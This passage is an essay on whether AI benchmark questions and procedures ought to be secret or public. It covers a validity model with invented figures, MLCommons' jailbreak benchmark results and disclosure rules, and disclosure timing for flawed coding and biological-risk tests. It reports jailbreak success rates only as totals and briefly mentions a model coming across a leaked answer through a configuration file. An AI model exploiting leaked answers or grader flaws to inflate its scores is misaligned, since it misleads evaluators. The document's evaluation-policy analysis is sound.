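δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses as models improve and questions leak, and A is what the maintainers add by renewing it. Publishing the questions raises δ, while publishing the procedures (such as who writes the questions, how the maintainers test for leaks and when they retire old items) raises A by making the maintainers more accountable. Over time B settles at A/δ. The following results apply this formula to invented values of A and δ.

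| Questions | Procedures | Lost each year (δ) | Added each year (A) | Long-run validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Open | 10% | 15 | 150 |
| Public | Open | 30% | 15 | 50 |
| Secret | Secret | 10% | 5 | 50 |

With these values, a completely secret benchmark is no better than a completely public one. Esposito and Zhang likewise warn that a private benchmark with hidden procedures can be captured by the firms it is supposed to measure.

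But they assume these opposite effects and don't measure them. Their model also leaves out the benefit of outsiders spotting mistakes in public questions. If outside corrections tripled the public benchmark's yearly renewal from 15 to 45, its long-run validity would also be 150. The argument for secret questions is therefore weakest for a new benchmark full of errors, and gets stronger once outsiders have found most of them.

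The industry group MLCommons has put a version of this compromise into practice. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight openly downloadable models resist known jailbreaks on 11 types of harmful request. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them.

MLCommons published an overall grade for each model. It reported results by type of harm and by class of jailbreak only as totals across all eight models. It reserves the jailbreak prompts, the code and the details of the grader for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Since nobody can take back a published result, it judged each disclosure by the worst harm that could realistically follow.

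MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled totals for weapons of mass harm. Experts advised that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can attach margins of error that include the grader's mistakes.

These rules mainly cover results and test materials, but MLCommons also applied them to flaws in its own benchmark. Maple and colleagues report that the AI grader tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, that its error rate was above their target, and that they left one jailbreak out of the analysis because the grader couldn't handle it. Readers can account for these flaws without learning how to fool the grader. Other maintainers could similarly report flaws by giving the number of affected questions, the direction of the error and its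 likely effect on scores.

Test makers can also publish only some of their questions. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that the jailbreak test builds on, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official test set. Outsiders can search the public set for faults. If they find that 5% of its questions are defective, and the maintainers drew both sets from the same pool, then roughly 5% of the private questions are probably defective too. Any fault in a shared grader affects both sets, so the maintainers can fix it for both after one report.

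A private part that a lab has never seen also helps to detect leaks, if it is large enough. In the earlier FrontierMath example, the 50 held-out problems gave a margin of error of about 13 points on the score gap between the two parts. With 12,000 prompts in each part, the margin would be about 1.3 points. Few tests of expert knowledge will ever have that many questions, so this check works best for tests whose questions are easy to write.

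### Secrecy also protects bad tests

Critics of secret tests point out that only the owner can find their flaws. FutureHouse could dispute the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read them. A private test with just as many doubtful answers might keep a good reputation for years, especially if it belongs to a lab that benefits from the scores.

Giving a few trusted people access doesn't fully replace public scrutiny. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. Two authorised reviewers would catch it 19% of the time, ten would catch it 65% of the time, and 50 members of the public would almost certainly catch it. In practice reviewers with similar training miss similar things, so the choice of reviewers matters as well as their number.

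The choice also matters for independence. MLCommons decides who may see its restricted material, and the only completed outside review that Maple and colleagues mention was a member organisation's review of the jailbreak code. Maple's co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A sceptic has to trust people whose employers develop AI models, though none of this suggests that the benchmark is biased.

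Secrecy is easier to defend when it is temporary. Once a maintainer retires a set of ordinary questions, it can publish them with the answers and grading records so that outsiders can check the old scores. A maintainer who expects this check has a good reason to look for mistakes now. This wouldn't work for questions about biological weapons, which stay dangerous after they are retired. Those tests need more reviewers from outside the lab, with the right to publish how many errors they found and whether those errors raised or lowered the scores.

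### Timing for a coding benchmark and a biological-risk test

Suppose one person finds that a public coding benchmark accepts solutions that don't work, and another finds that a confidential test of biological knowledge rejects correct answers.

| | Public coding benchmark | Confidential biological-risk test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that others find the flaw | High, because anyone can search the benchmark cheaply | Low, because few people can see the questions |
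| What full publication gives away | Little that an AI audit wouldn't find | Dangerous answers, or the name of a model that is more capable than its score suggests |
| Harm from saying nothing | Buyers and rankings rely on inflated scores | A lab may release a dangerous model |

For the coding benchmark, the evidence favours acting quickly. The maintainer should warn users within days that the scores are unreliable, since they can protect themselves as soon as they know. A warning might prompt a dishonest developer to start searching for the flaw, but such a developer already has strong reason to search. The maintainer can withhold the details while preparing a repair, but for no more than CERT/CC's 45 days if a cheap tool can find the flaw in minutes. If the flaw is obvious to anyone who opens the grader's code, withholding the details achieves nothing.

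Anyone who finds a flaw in the biological test should disclose it privately sooner and publish it much later. The lab's safety staff and the government institute that tested the model should hear about it on the same day. Correcting the test in public would be a mistake, since the corrected answer could be the dangerous information.

The RAND data lend some support to keeping such details secret for months, since outsiders found less than 1% of the private collection in 90 days. But outsiders had found 40% over 14 years, which suggests that evaluators shouldn't rely on one set of secret questions indefinitely. The comparison is loose, because test questions aren't software. Some kinds of flaws may also be unsafe to leave alone even if people rarely rediscover them, because a model taking the test could come across a leaked answer by itself, as happened with CAISI's configuration file.

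The public should still learn that the biological test went wrong. If the lab controls access to the model, it can add safeguards first, and the institute can then publish a short statement that names the model, the direction of the error and what the lab did about it. The institute should set the publication date, and 90 days is a reasonable limit, because without a deadline the lab would have little reason to hurry.

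An openly downloadable model is harder to deal with because nobody can add safeguards to copies people already have, and naming the model would show malicious users which one to download. In that case, the institute could follow MLCommons and report the flaw only as part of a total across several models, while privately warning the developer and the authorities who prepare for biological attacks.
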